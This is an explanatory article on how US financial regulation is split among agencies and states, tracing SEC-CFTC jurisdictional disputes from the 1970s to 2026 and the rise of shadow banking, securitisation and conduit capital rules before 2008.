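# Divided financial regulators in the United States and the gaps around shadow banking, crypto assets and AI

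## Who regulates American finance, and how a gap arises

Congress has divided financial regulation in the United States among several federal agencies, and the states also supervise banks, insurers and lenders. An agency may act only where a statute gives it authority, and most of these statutes cover one kind of institution, such as banks, or one kind of product, such as shares or futures contracts. The regulatory perimeter is the line between the activities a regulator may supervise and those it may not.

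Problems tend to arise near that line. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a lot of bank-like business grew outside bank supervision. Some years later, two federal agencies began a long dispute over which of them, if either, had authority over crypto assets. Artificial intelligence now raises a related problem, because the American agencies that regulate medicines, cars and banking each oversee its use in their own field, while newer bodies deal with the most capable models.

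### The federal agencies and the states

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) groups the federal regulators by what they oversee: institutions that take deposits, securities and derivatives markets, government-sponsored lenders, and consumer products. Eight agencies oversee nearly all of these areas.

| Agency | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, federal thrifts (savings institutions that specialised in home loans), federal branches of foreign banks |
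| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks or thrifts; state banks that join the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System and state thrifts; it also insures deposits and winds up failed banks |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Credit unions with a federal charter or federal insurance |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stock exchanges, brokers, investment funds and their advisers, rating agencies, securities sold to the public |
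| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures exchanges and brokers, and most of the market in swaps |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which support the mortgage market |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer products; banks with more than $10 billion in assets; mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders |

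A ninth agency, the Farm Credit Administration, supervises only lenders to agriculture.

The states hold more power than this list suggests. They can charter banks, so a new bank chooses its regulators when it chooses its charter. The OCC regulates banks with a national charter, while those with a state charter are regulated by the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The states also handle almost all insurance regulation. *Financial Regulation* (2016), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the number of insurance regulators at 56: one for each of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. States also license nonbank lenders and money transmitters.

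One corporate group can therefore answer to many agencies. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023) gives the example of a financial holding company, a parent that owns several kinds of financial firm. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent, the OCC supervises its national bank, and the SEC supervises its securities firm. The CFPB may supervise its loan company. Besides answering to its primary regulator, a bank that trades derivatives must follow CFTC or SEC rules for that business.

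### Four ways to divide the work

Countries have tried four main ways of organizing financial supervision. Under institution-based regulation, a firm's legal type determines which agency oversees everything it does. Under product-based regulation, which American texts often call functional regulation, an instrument's legal type determines which agency oversees it, whoever sells it. The "twin peaks" model, which Australia has used since 1998, divides supervision by objective, with one agency monitoring whether firms can pay their debts and another policing how they treat customers and markets. The fourth model is a single integrated agency, such as the United Kingdom's Financial Services Authority, which supervised most of the financial sector from 2001 until 2013.

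None of these designs removes all boundaries. An institution-based regulator can miss an activity it oversees in one kind of firm when another kind conducts it. A product-based regulator may know every trade in its market without knowing whether a trader is close to failure. Twin peaks separates the regulation of solvency from that of conduct, even though mistreating customers can make a firm insolvent. An integrated agency has the fewest internal borders, but if its staff misjudge a risk, there is no second agency to correct them.

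The United States mixes the approaches. It supervises banks and insurers mainly by institution, and securities and derivatives mainly by product and market. Congress added some regulation by objective in 2010, when it created the CFPB solely to protect consumers, though with exemptions for car dealers, estate agents and insurers, among others. A firm's legal type still matters most. The Congressional Research Service says jurisdiction over institutions typically follows "charter type, not function", so two firms can conduct a similar activity under different rules and regulators.

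### Why banks have supervisors who look at their risks

Regulators also enforce different kinds of rules. Banks face prudential regulation, which covers capital, liquidity and risk and is meant to keep them solvent and able to pay. They are regulated this way because they make long-term loans, often thirty-year mortgages, with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. This practice, called maturity transformation, benefits both borrowers and depositors, but it exposes the bank to a run, in which short-term creditors rush to withdraw first because those who wait may receive less.

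For example, a bank might have 100 in assets, while a company that is not legally a bank holds securities made from mortgages similar to the bank's. The company funds these securities with asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt issued by a vehicle that holds loans or securities.

| | Bank | Company without a bank charter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Long-term assets | 90 in home loans | 90 in mortgage securities |
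| Short-term debt | 92 in deposits | 92 in commercial paper |
| Equity (the owners' stake) | 8 | 8 |

Both are solvent. Now suppose that long-term assets sold in a hurry fetch only 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw 42, the bank pays 10 from cash and has to sell loans with a face value of 40 to raise the other 32. This leaves loans of 50 against deposits of 50, so the bank's equity is gone even though every homeowner has kept up with payments. If all the depositors withdraw, the bank can raise only 10 + 72 = 82 against debts of 92. It pays depositors in full until the money runs out, and the last ones get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw too, even if he thinks the loans are sound.

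Let L be the long-term assets, E the equity and d the discount in a forced sale. If all short-term creditors leave, the firm cannot pay them in full once the loss on the sale, d × L, exceeds E, which happens when d exceeds E/L. With the numbers above, this limit is 8/90, or about 9%. More equity or more cash in place of loans raises the limit, which is why prudential rules set requirements for both capital and liquidity.

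This arithmetic does not depend on a bank charter. Holders of the company's commercial paper can run by declining to lend again when the paper falls due, and the company must then sell its securities at whatever price it can get. The same can happen with a repo, a short-term loan in the form of a sale of securities with an agreement to buy them back. The lender may refuse to renew the loan or may demand more collateral. Shadow banking means funding long-term or risky assets with short-term, run-prone debt outside the supervised banking system.

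The company lacks the bank's protections. The FDIC insures each depositor's individual accounts at a bank up to a combined $250,000, which removes most small depositors' reason to run. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral so that they don't have to sell assets in a hurry. Both protections expose taxpayers to losses, and Labonte traces prudential supervision to that exposure and to the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others. Examiners can order a bank to cut back risky lending and can ultimately revoke its charter.

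The government has made few promises to repay investors in securities markets, so the SEC mostly requires firms to disclose their risks and generally has no power to limit them. Its capital rule for brokers looks much like a bank rule, but its main purpose is to make a failing broker stop trading while it can still pay its customers. When an activity moves from a bank into securities markets, it therefore passes to a regulator that focuses on disclosure rather than on limiting risk.

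### One mortgage exposure in four legal forms

Suppose four investors each take on $10 million of exposure to the same home loans. Each would lose about $1 million if defaults cut the loans' value by a tenth, but the law treats the four positions quite differently.

| Form of the exposure | Main federal regulator | Main kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the books of a national bank | OCC, with the FDIC as insurer | Capital, liquidity, regular examination |
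| A mortgage-backed security sold to the public | SEC | Disclosure to buyers |
| A credit default swap, in which the investor pays out if the mortgage debt defaults | SEC if the swap refers to one security or a narrow group; CFTC if it refers to a broad index | Registration of dealers, reporting of trades, central clearing for many swaps |
| A share in a mutual fund that holds mortgage securities | SEC | Disclosure, and duties on the fund and its adviser |

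Oversight also depends on what kind of firm makes the loans or holds the security. The OCC examines a mortgage security bought by a national bank as part of the bank's portfolio, while the state insurance department examines one bought by a life insurer. If a mortgage company with no bank charter makes the original loans, the CFPB and the states oversee its dealings with borrowers, but no federal agency examines it for solvency the way the OCC examines a bank.

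Capital requirements also differ. The bank must hold some capital against its loans, and since 2010 the law has also provided for capital standards for swap dealers, but a private buyer of the security or the fund share doesn't have to hold any. Each regulator may do its own job well while nobody adds up the $40 million. Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), made up of the regulators, in 2010 partly to look across their separate areas.

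### Gaps, arbitrage, unused authority and overlap

People often blame "fragmentation" for any failure in this system, but the word covers problems with different causes and different cures.

A jurisdictional gap is an activity that no regulator has authority to supervise. Some gaps arise because regulation is outdated. Dodaro (2009), then the acting head of GAO, told a congressional panel that arrangements put in place over 150 years had not kept pace with new markets and products. Other gaps are deliberate. According to Labonte, no American agency has regulatory authority over the foreign exchange market, although currency trading runs to trillions of dollars a day. The CFTC has authority mainly over derivatives and much less over the underlying commodities.

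A gap can also be partial. Before 2010, most payday lenders and independent mortgage companies had no federal supervisor, though some federal and state consumer laws applied to them. Congress closed that gap when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In December 2024 the CFPB issued a rule extending its examinations to certain digital payment and wallet companies, but Congress then overturned it. The usual way to close a gap is to grant new legal authority. Merging two agencies that both lack the power to act would not close it.

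Regulatory arbitrage can occur even without a gap in regulation, because a firm can change the legal form of an activity to get lighter rules while the economic substance stays the same. Critics told Congress that, before 2010, a lender could pick the charter that came with the most accommodating regulator. An industry association told GAO that traders may move the same position between the swaps and futures markets if the rules for the two differ enough. But some regulators and market participants told GAO that competition among bank regulators encourages new approaches and lets a business find an agency suited to its operations. The disagreement is about why firms move. A regulator that understands a business better may attract it for good reasons, but an agency that fears losing firms also has a reason to go easy on them. Aligning the rules more closely would weaken that incentive while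 still letting firms choose their regulator.

A gap can also arise when a regulator has authority but does not use it, as happened at the CFPB in 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026) describes the agency's broad powers over mortgage companies, payday lenders and large banks, all of which remain in the statute. In February 2025 the agency froze much of its regulatory, supervisory and enforcement work. It later said that it would halve the number of its supervisory exercises and shift its attention from nonbanks to banks. The administration tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to 200 and then to 556, plans that are still before the courts, and Congress lowered the ceiling on the agency's funding for the 2025 fiscal year from $823 million to $446 million. In the first 18 months of the administration the CFPB opened one new public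 enforcement action. Under these conditions a lender can escape examination even though the law still allows the CFPB to examine it. Supporters of the change see relief from costly rules, and opponents see a loss of protection.

Overlap is the opposite of a gap, with several agencies holding authority over the same firm or activity. GAO's 2016 study focused mainly on overlap and distinguished it from two related terms. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals or activities, or deal with similar beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that they do the same thing to the same institution. GAO's auditors read the statutes and earlier reviews, interviewed officials, and held four discussion groups with former regulators, industry and consumer representatives, and independent experts.

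After 2010, the CFTC had to write rules for swaps and the SEC for "security-based" swaps. Participants in the discussion group said traders do not make this distinction because the two products are functionally identical. They estimated that the CFTC oversaw more than 90 percent of the market. By December 2015, the CFTC had finished rules in 33 of the 38 areas on its list, and the SEC in 18 of 29. The agencies also differed on when an investment fund counts as a "U.S. person". Firms that had built systems for one agency's rules could not know whether those systems would satisfy the other's. In banking, GAO pointed to its reviews from the early 1990s, which found that four agencies examined banks with different scope, frequency and methods, even when judging something as basic as how much a bank should set aside for bad loans.

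This evidence shows real costs and inconsistency, but it is weaker proof that a simpler structure would have done better. GAO collected cases and opinions but did not weigh total costs against total benefits, and it acknowledged that agencies had already dealt with most of the older problems it cited. State officials and consumer groups told GAO that a second regulator can act when the first is slow. An older GAO report with the same main title, *Financial Regulation*, concluded that structure can help or hinder regulators but cannot alone ensure that they reach their goals, because they also need the right people, tools and procedures.

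Congress has largely kept the existing division of regulators. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) suggested that Congress consider fewer bank regulators and a combined regulator for securities and derivatives. As of February 2025, GAO still listed the suggestion as only partially addressed, based on modest steps such as permission for the SEC and the CFTC to fund a joint advisory committee. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Regulators Seek More Enforcement, Exam Coordination* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the two agencies planned to align their examinations and enforcement for firms that both regulate, and that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, declared the era of duplicative enforcement over. Such coordination can spare a firm two penalties for the same conduct, but it does not give either agency any power that Congress has withheld from both.

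## How each market got its own regulator, 1863 to 1989

Congress built this structure one law at a time, usually after a crisis, and rarely took powers away from existing agencies. Their mandates worked fairly well while banks, company shares and grain futures were separate businesses, but began to conflict in the 1970s, when exchanges in Chicago started selling futures on financial assets.

### One law for each crisis

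In 1863 the federal government needed money for the Civil War. The country also had no uniform paper currency, because state-chartered banks printed their own notes. Under the National Currency Act of that year, new national banks bought federal bonds and issued standard notes backed by them. The act also created the OCC to charter and examine these banks. Congress then taxed the notes of state banks so heavily that they stopped issuing them. Many state banks survived by taking deposits, which is why the country still has both state and national banks.

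The OCC could examine a bank but had no money to lend it during a run. In the Panic of 1907, the financier J. P. Morgan had to organize private rescue loans. In 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve, whose twelve regional banks could lend to their members. National banks had to join, while membership was optional for state banks.

About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, created the FDIC to insure deposits. It also made firms choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities (selling new issues to investors). With the two businesses in different firms, it mattered less whether Congress assigned regulators by institution or by product.

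Securities law was a response to the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that offer securities to the public to register them and disclose their finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and governs later trading. Two more laws followed in 1940, after heavy borrowing and self-dealing by managers had ruined many investment trusts. The Investment Company Act limits both practices in funds, and the Investment Advisers Act requires advisers to register.

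Futures came under a different department, the Department of Agriculture. A futures contract is a standardized promise to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Grain merchants use futures to fix their prices in advance, while speculators take on the risk hoping to profit. Farmers had long blamed speculators for swings in crop prices, and the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, which the department enforced, was aimed mainly at manipulation. It covered a list of farm products and banned options on them.

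Since this was farm policy, the House and Senate agriculture committees have handled it ever since. Securities bills went to the Senate Banking Committee and, until 2001, to the House committee responsible for commerce. A committee writes its agency's statute and holds hearings where the agency and its industry appear, so its members lose influence if the agency's work moves elsewhere. In its report on the *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, the House Committee on Agriculture (1982) accepted one compromise with the SEC but promised to "vigorously oppose any attempt to further reduce the authority" of the futures regulator.

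### Two open-ended definitions

In the 1934 Act, Congress defined "security" with a long list that includes notes, stocks, bonds and investment contracts and ends with "any instrument commonly known as a 'security'". The last phrase is deliberately loose, because if the law covered only shares and bonds, a promoter could sell the same investment under another name, a simple form of regulatory arbitrage. Courts have applied the definition to some unlikely investments, including plots in an orange grove sold with a contract for someone else to harvest the fruit. The Supreme Court's test for an "investment contract", known as the Howey test, comes from the orange grove case.

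The definition of "commodity" is even wider. Until 1974 it was mostly a list of crops. Congress then added all other goods and articles except onions, whose futures it had banned in 1958. It also added "all services, rights, and interests" in which people trade futures now or may later. The definition is circular, because almost anything becomes a commodity once an exchange lists a future on it. This definition was also broad for a reason, since exchanges were inventing contracts faster than Congress could add names to a list.

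An asset counts as a security because of what its holder owns or has been promised, and as a commodity if a futures market exists for it. A government bond can therefore be both.

### The futures law of 1974

By the early 1970s, futures on coffee, sugar and foreign currencies were trading without a federal regulator. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974 closed that gap by widening the definition of a commodity and moving regulation of futures from the Department of Agriculture to a new independent agency, the CFTC. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee said the aim was "to fill all regulatory gaps".

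The Chicago Board of Trade, then the leading futures exchange, had lobbied for a single regulator, and Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over transactions "involving" contracts for future delivery. A second clause preserved the SEC's existing authority "except as hereinabove provided", so the SEC kept its powers over securities unless the first clause removed them. Congress had not explained how far the first clause applied when the commodity was itself a security.

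At the Treasury's request, Congress also excluded dealings in foreign currency and government securities, unless they were futures traded on an exchange. Congress did this to spare banks a second regulator. The exclusion helps explain the gap in the oversight of currency trading.

### Futures and options on Ginnie Mae certificates

The first dispute arose within months. The Government National Mortgage Association, or Ginnie Mae, guarantees certificates that give holders a share of the payments from a pool of government-backed mortgages. The guarantee covers those payments, but the certificates still lose value when interest rates rise. In September 1975 the CFTC approved a Board of Trade futures contract that let mortgage bankers protect themselves against that loss, and trading began on 20 October.

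Three weeks later, in November 1975, SEC chairman Roderick Hills wrote to his counterpart at the CFTC, arguing that the certificates were securities and that futures on them were too. Most of the letter consisted of fourteen practical questions, including who would license the brokers, who would police what they told customers, and whether the law gave any real basis for separating options on securities from futures on them.

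The last of these questions was particularly hard. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives its buyer the right to sell. Suppose a trader buys a call and sells a put on the same asset, both at 100 and for the same date. If the asset ends at 120, the call brings in 20 and the put expires unused. If it ends at 85, the call is worthless and the trader must pay 100 for something worth 85, a loss of 15. A future bought at 100 gives exactly the same results. With final price S and fixed price K, the two options together pay

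max(S − K, 0) − max(K − S, 0) = S − K,

which is also the payoff of the future. Any law that sends options to one agency and futures to another therefore allows traders to build the same position under either.

The CFTC answered the letter by approving futures on Treasury bills and publishing a legal memorandum defending its exclusive authority. The SEC asked Congress to change the law in 1975 and again in 1978, but failed both times. Meanwhile, trading in financial and currency futures grew from under one million contracts in 1977 to well over 25 million in 1981, according to *The SEC-CFTC Accord*, a speech Longstreth (1982) gave as an SEC commissioner.

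In February 1981 the SEC allowed the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) to trade options on Ginnie Mae certificates. The Chicago Board of Trade had founded the CBOE after a flat grain business in the 1960s led it to turn to stock options, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Now it sued to block the new options because they would compete with its own Ginnie Mae futures, of which it had sold about 2.3 million that year.

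In *Board of Trade v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1982), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled that Ginnie Mae options belonged to the CFTC. The SEC had argued that the CFTC's exclusive authority covered only futures and options on futures. The majority disagreed because Congress had written "involving", a broader word than "in". It reasoned that the options "involved" the existing Ginnie Mae futures because they served the same hedging purpose and prices in one market would affect the other.

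The SEC had good evidence for its position. The Senate committee behind the 1974 Act had written that the CFTC would have no authority over puts and calls on securities. The majority read this as referring to ordinary company shares, and noted that Congress had deleted a similar exclusion from the Treasury's draft. It also held that exchange-traded options on Ginnie Mae certificates were not securities, because the 1934 definition mentioned warrants and rights to purchase but not puts and calls.

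This left no regulator able to approve the options. The SEC had no power over them. The CFTC had exclusive power but could not allow them until it went back to Congress, because it had suspended commodity options in 1978 after persistent abuses and Congress had written the ban into law. Judge Cudahy, dissenting in the Seventh Circuit, objected that the majority had thrown into disarray an agreement the two agencies had just reached.

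### The Shad-Johnson Accord

John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, both chairmen since 1981, negotiated that agreement while the case was pending. The court held that agencies cannot change their jurisdiction by agreement between themselves, so a statute was needed. Congress finished enacting the agreement's terms, almost word for word, in January 1983, and the Supreme Court vacated the Ginnie Mae ruling as moot.

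| Product | Regulator under the accord |
|---|---|
| Options on securities, including Ginnie Mae certificates, and on stock indexes | SEC |
| Futures on Treasury and Ginnie Mae securities, and options on those futures | CFTC |
| Futures on broad stock indexes, and options on those futures | CFTC, if the index passes set tests |
| Options on foreign currency | SEC on securities exchanges, CFTC on futures exchanges |
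| Futures on one company's shares or on a single municipal bond | None: trading banned |

An index future had to settle in cash, resist manipulation and track the whole market or a substantial part of it. According to GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000), Congress's one substantial change to the agencies' text was to let the SEC veto an index future that failed these tests. Treadway (1983), speaking for the SEC, opposed a proposed energy index future because over 99 percent of the index's value came from companies in a few businesses such as offshore drilling and oil production. A future on such a narrow index could have substituted for the banned contracts on single shares.

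Longstreth openly called the accord a compromise. He said a logician might have put securities and all their derivatives under one agency, but Congress had already refused that. He expected trouble because competing products would now trade under different rules and each agency would want its own exchanges to do well. Bank regulation had already shown the danger of what Arthur Burns, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had called "competition in laxity". Longstreth guessed that the two rulebooks would gradually converge.

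### A product that was both a security and a future

The accord settled the question of options but left the exclusive clause in place. In 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade "index participations", and two other exchanges followed. Suppose a stock index stands at 300 and each unit is worth 100 times the index. The buyer pays $30,000 at once, receives quarterly payments roughly equal to the dividends on the shares, and can sell the unit at any time. On a quarterly cash-out day the buyer can also demand the unit's current value, which would be $33,000 if the index had risen to 330. The seller must pay that sum but need not own any shares.

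This product looked much like a mutual fund to a buyer, and the SEC approved it in April 1989 as a form of stock. But it looked like an index future to a seller, who had to pay the value of an index on a later date, so the CFTC and the Chicago futures exchanges said it was theirs.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook found that the product had some features of a future and some of a security but did not fully match either, and he could not call either agency's reading wrong. But by law, the CFTC alone could regulate an instrument that was both a future and a security, unless it was an option on a security. The court therefore set aside the SEC's approval, although the product had been trading on three exchanges since May.

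The SEC had argued that investors would lose a useful product because the futures exchanges had no plans to offer it. Easterbrook replied that a contract's legal nature cannot depend on who wants to sell it, and that some futures exchange would list the product if investors wanted it. Four years later, in 1993, the American Stock Exchange, one of the losers in the case, listed a fund that gave investors most of what they had wanted. The fund held the shares of the S&P 500 index, which plainly made it a security, and this legal form was chosen partly to keep it under the SEC's jurisdiction.

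Easterbrook thought such disputes would recur with each new instrument unless the agencies were merged or the statute cleanly separated their jurisdictions. He doubted that a clean separation would last, because new products would appear along any boundary. The CFTC defended the existing arrangement by arguing that two agencies give an inventor two chances of approval. That argument holds only for products that either agency may approve, which excludes those under the exclusive clause, as the stock exchanges had just discovered.

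### What the ban on single-stock futures cost

The ban on futures on individual shares was supposed to be temporary. The agencies could not agree on who should regulate these futures, and Longstreth called the delay "a very modest cost". The agencies planned a joint study aimed at lifting the ban, but SEC officials told GAO that the study never took place because studies of the market falls of 1987 and 1989 took priority.

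There were reasons for caution about single-stock futures. A company insider with secret news could have bought a future instead of the share, and futures law had no ban on insider trading comparable to the one for shares. Futures buyers could also put down a smaller deposit, or margin, than share buyers. But GAO found in 2000 that investors could already take similar positions in other ways. American exchanges traded options on more than 2,600 individual stocks, and banks sold equity swaps, private contracts whose payments follow a share price, with a worldwide face value of about $146 billion. The swaps carried a legal risk, because any swap that a court classed as a future would have been illegal and unenforceable.

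The amount of trading lost may have been small. Nine foreign exchanges offered single-stock futures, and in 1998 these contracts made up less than 1 percent of foreign futures volume. GAO's evidence therefore suggests that legal uncertainty and restricted competition were the clearer harms.

In September 2000 the SEC and the CFTC agreed to regulate single-stock futures jointly. Each would remain the main regulator of its own exchanges and brokers, and the CFTC would keep sole authority over broad indexes (CFTC 2000). According to a CFTC summary, the deal replaced the accord's general wording with numerical limits. To count as broad under one of two tests, an index needed at least ten securities, with none above 30 percent of the weight and the top five at no more than 60 percent, among other conditions. Congress legalized single-stock futures that December in the Commodity Futures Modernization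 Act, which also exempted many swaps from regulation.

Only two exchanges registered to trade single stock futures, and both have closed. The last, OneChicago, closed in September 2020, and TradeInformer's *CME Group to launch single stock futures this summer* attributes its long struggle to competition from stock options. In an article for FIA, the futures industry's trade association, a former CFTC commissioner who had worked on the 2000 law in the Senate noted that some critics blame regulation by two agencies, while others blame margin rules borrowed from the stock market. These explanations are hard to separate because the high margin was part of the joint regime, and the options market had grown for almost two decades while the ban kept single stock futures out. But the low volumes abroad suggest that demand might have been weak under any regulator.

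A new attempt is under way. In July 2025 CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, asked to settle such contracts at a share's closing price instead of its opening price. The SEC invited comments in February 2026 and granted the request, with conditions, on 10 July. CME is a futures exchange under the CFTC, yet it waited almost a year for the SEC's decision on this one term. It also had to file a notice with the SEC in April to register as an exchange for these products. On 27 July it listed futures on 55 stocks, with smaller versions for 22 (CME Group, 2026). By October there were concerns that SEC rules on short selling and market access might discourage brokers and clearing firms from taking part, as Clancy (2026) reported in *Regulatory clarity urged for CME's single-stock futures*.

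Perpetual contracts, which follow an asset's price but never expire, are also putting pressure on the boundary. In June 2026 the SEC's director of trading and markets said in a speech, published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Director of Trading and Markets Speaks on Harmonization*, that it was still an open question whether these contracts are futures or swaps. The CFTC has approved perpetual contracts on individual stocks. According to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*, a group backed by the owner of the CBOE sued almost immediately, accusing the agency of putting investors at risk.

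## How bank-like activity grew outside bank supervision, 1971 to 2007

While the SEC and the CFTC argued over new contracts, lending was undergoing a larger change. In the 1960s a bank or thrift typically made a home loan, funded it with deposits and kept it until the borrower repaid it. By 2006 a mortgage company, a securities dealer, several shell companies and a money market fund could each do part of that work. Each part had its own regulator or none, and no agency was responsible for the whole process.

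*Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the liabilities of the shadow banking system at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against about $14 trillion for banks. The $22 trillion counts some money more than once. If a vehicle holds a $100 mortgage security and sells $100 of commercial paper to a money market fund, which issues $100 of shares, the same loan adds $300 to the total. The total also includes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The estimate shows that shadow banking had grown to a scale comparable with banking, but not that it supplied more credit than banks did.

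### Interest caps and the first money market funds

Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and whose shares many investors treat as cash, owe their early growth to limits on the interest banks could pay. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rate on savings accounts, partly to stop banks from competing for deposits and taking bigger risks to cover the interest. In 1971 Bruce Bent and Henry Brown founded the first money market fund, the Reserve Fund, which gave small savers a share in debt that normally sold only in large amounts. In 1981 a bank could pay at most 5.25 percent on an ordinary savings account, while three-month Treasury bills yielded about 14 percent. Assets in money market funds rose from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $200 billion at the end of 1982.

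Congress began to phase out the caps on savings rates in 1980, yet money market funds kept growing, so the caps explain the funds' origin better than their later size. Banks still could not pay interest on business checking accounts until 2011, which gave company treasurers a reason to keep spare cash in the funds.

The SEC also helped money market funds grow by adopting a rule in 1983 that let a fund hold its share price at exactly $1, as long as it kept within limits on the maturity and credit quality of its assets. A fund whose assets are worth 99.6 cents a share can still pay $1 to anyone who leaves, and the remaining shareholders bear the difference. Shareholders therefore have a reason to leave before others do, much as bank depositors do, but the fund has neither deposit insurance nor a capital requirement.

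### One mortgage from lender to money market fund

Suppose a borrower with a weak credit record takes out a home loan in California in 2006 from a mortgage company without a bank charter. The company funds itself with commercial paper and notes instead of deposits, and it plans to sell the loan within weeks. The loan is then held temporarily in a conduit, a shell company that buys loans with money it raises by issuing asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP).

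A securities dealer next securitises the loan by transferring it, along with thousands of others, to a trust that sells securities backed by the borrowers' payments. The trust divides its securities into classes, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool of $100 million supports $80 million of senior securities, $15 million of middle-ranking ones and a first-loss piece of $5 million. If the pool loses $8 million, the first-loss piece loses all $5 million, the middle tranche loses $3 million and the senior tranche loses nothing. With this protection, a pool of weak loans could yield a large amount of securities rated AAA, the highest grade.

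The middle tranches were harder to sell. Dealers bought them from many pools and used them to back a new set of senior and junior securities, called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Suppose each middle tranche covers pool losses between 5 and 20 percent, and 70 percent of the CDO's securities are senior. If every pool loses 8 percent, each middle tranche loses 3/15 of its value, or 20 percent, and the CDO's junior classes absorb all of it. If every pool loses 12 percent, each middle tranche loses 7/15, or about 47 percent. The junior classes can absorb only 30 percentage points of that loss, so the senior class absorbs the other 17, nearly a quarter of its value. The senior securities of the original pools would lose nothing.

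The CDO's top rating therefore depended on the pools not all doing badly at once. Pozsar and colleagues write that rating agencies, risk managers, investors and regulators underestimated how closely the prices of such assets would move together in a crisis.

Many buyers of the senior securities paid for them with short-term borrowing. Some were conduits that sold asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), and others were structured investment vehicles (SIVs), similar shells that also issued longer-term notes. Dealers and hedge funds relied more on repo. In each case the final lender could be a money market fund, whose shareholders could withdraw on any day. Low-quality mortgages usually passed through seven or more steps before money market funds would accept the result, while car loans and credit card debt generally needed three.

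| Link | Regulator before 2008 | What lay outside its powers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbank mortgage lender | State licensing departments; the Federal Trade Commission could sue over deception | No federal agency examined the lender for solvency, and a state could not follow the loan once the lender had sold it |
| Conduit that stores the loan | None of its own; bank agencies examined the sponsoring bank and its guarantees | The capital and liquidity of the conduit as a separate company |
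| Securitisation | SEC, for securities sold to the public | Rejecting a security because the loans behind it were bad |
| CDO | SEC, mostly limited to pursuing fraud, because dealers sold CDOs privately to large investors | Reviewing the offering documents before sale |
| Repo borrowing by a dealer | SEC for securities firms, bank agencies for banks | The repo market as a whole, including how much collateral lenders demanded |
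| Money market fund | SEC | Insuring the fund, lending to it, or examining the bank that guaranteed its ABCP |

Rating agencies linked several steps in this chain. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect them, but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. At the start of the chain, the Federal Reserve had been able since 1994 to ban abusive terms in home loans from any lender, but this power protected borrowers and did not cover lenders' solvency.

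### Repo and the bankruptcy exemption

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay normally stops its creditors from seizing or selling its property while the court sorts out their claims. A money market fund that has promised its shareholders cash the next day cannot wait for the court. In 1982, after the securities dealer Lombard-Wall failed, a bankruptcy judge treated its repos as secured loans and blocked its lenders from selling the collateral.

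Congress responded in 1984 by exempting repos on Treasury securities, federal agency securities and some bank paper from the bankruptcy stay. In 2005 it extended the exemption to repos on mortgage loans and mortgage-related securities. Supporters wanted to keep one dealer's failure from spreading to the firms that had lent to it. But a lender who can sell the collateral at once has less reason to study the borrower, and if many lenders sell together, they push prices down for everyone. The 2005 extension was too late to explain most of the growth in repo, but it came when subprime lending was near its peak.

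### Capital for a loan and capital for a guarantee

Bank supervisors themselves wrote the rule that did most to encourage conduits. Under the international standards of 1988, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. For an amount A with risk weight w, the requirement was

capital = 8% × w × c × A,

where c is a conversion factor. It equals 1 for an asset on the bank's own balance sheet and is lower for some promises to pay later. Ordinary business loans had a risk weight of 100 percent, so $100 of them required $8. If the bank moved the loans to a conduit and gave it a "liquidity guarantee" of a year or less, c was zero and so was the requirement. Supervisors assumed that such a guarantee covered only a shortage of cash, not bad loans.

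The accounting rules changed after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. In 2003 the private board that sets American accounting standards required many companies to bring such vehicles onto their balance sheets. Without a change in the capital rules, banks would have had to hold full capital against the loans in their conduits.

In July 2004 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision issued a joint rule that permanently excluded conduit assets from risk-weighted assets. The rule also raised c, the credit conversion factor, for short-term guarantees from zero to 10 percent, so a bank guaranteeing the same $100 of loans now needed $0.80 of capital.

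| $100 of assets | Risk weight | Capital if the bank holds them | Capital if it guarantees a conduit that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business loans | 100% | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Standard home loans | 50% | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| AAA-rated securities | 20% | $1.60 | $0.16 |

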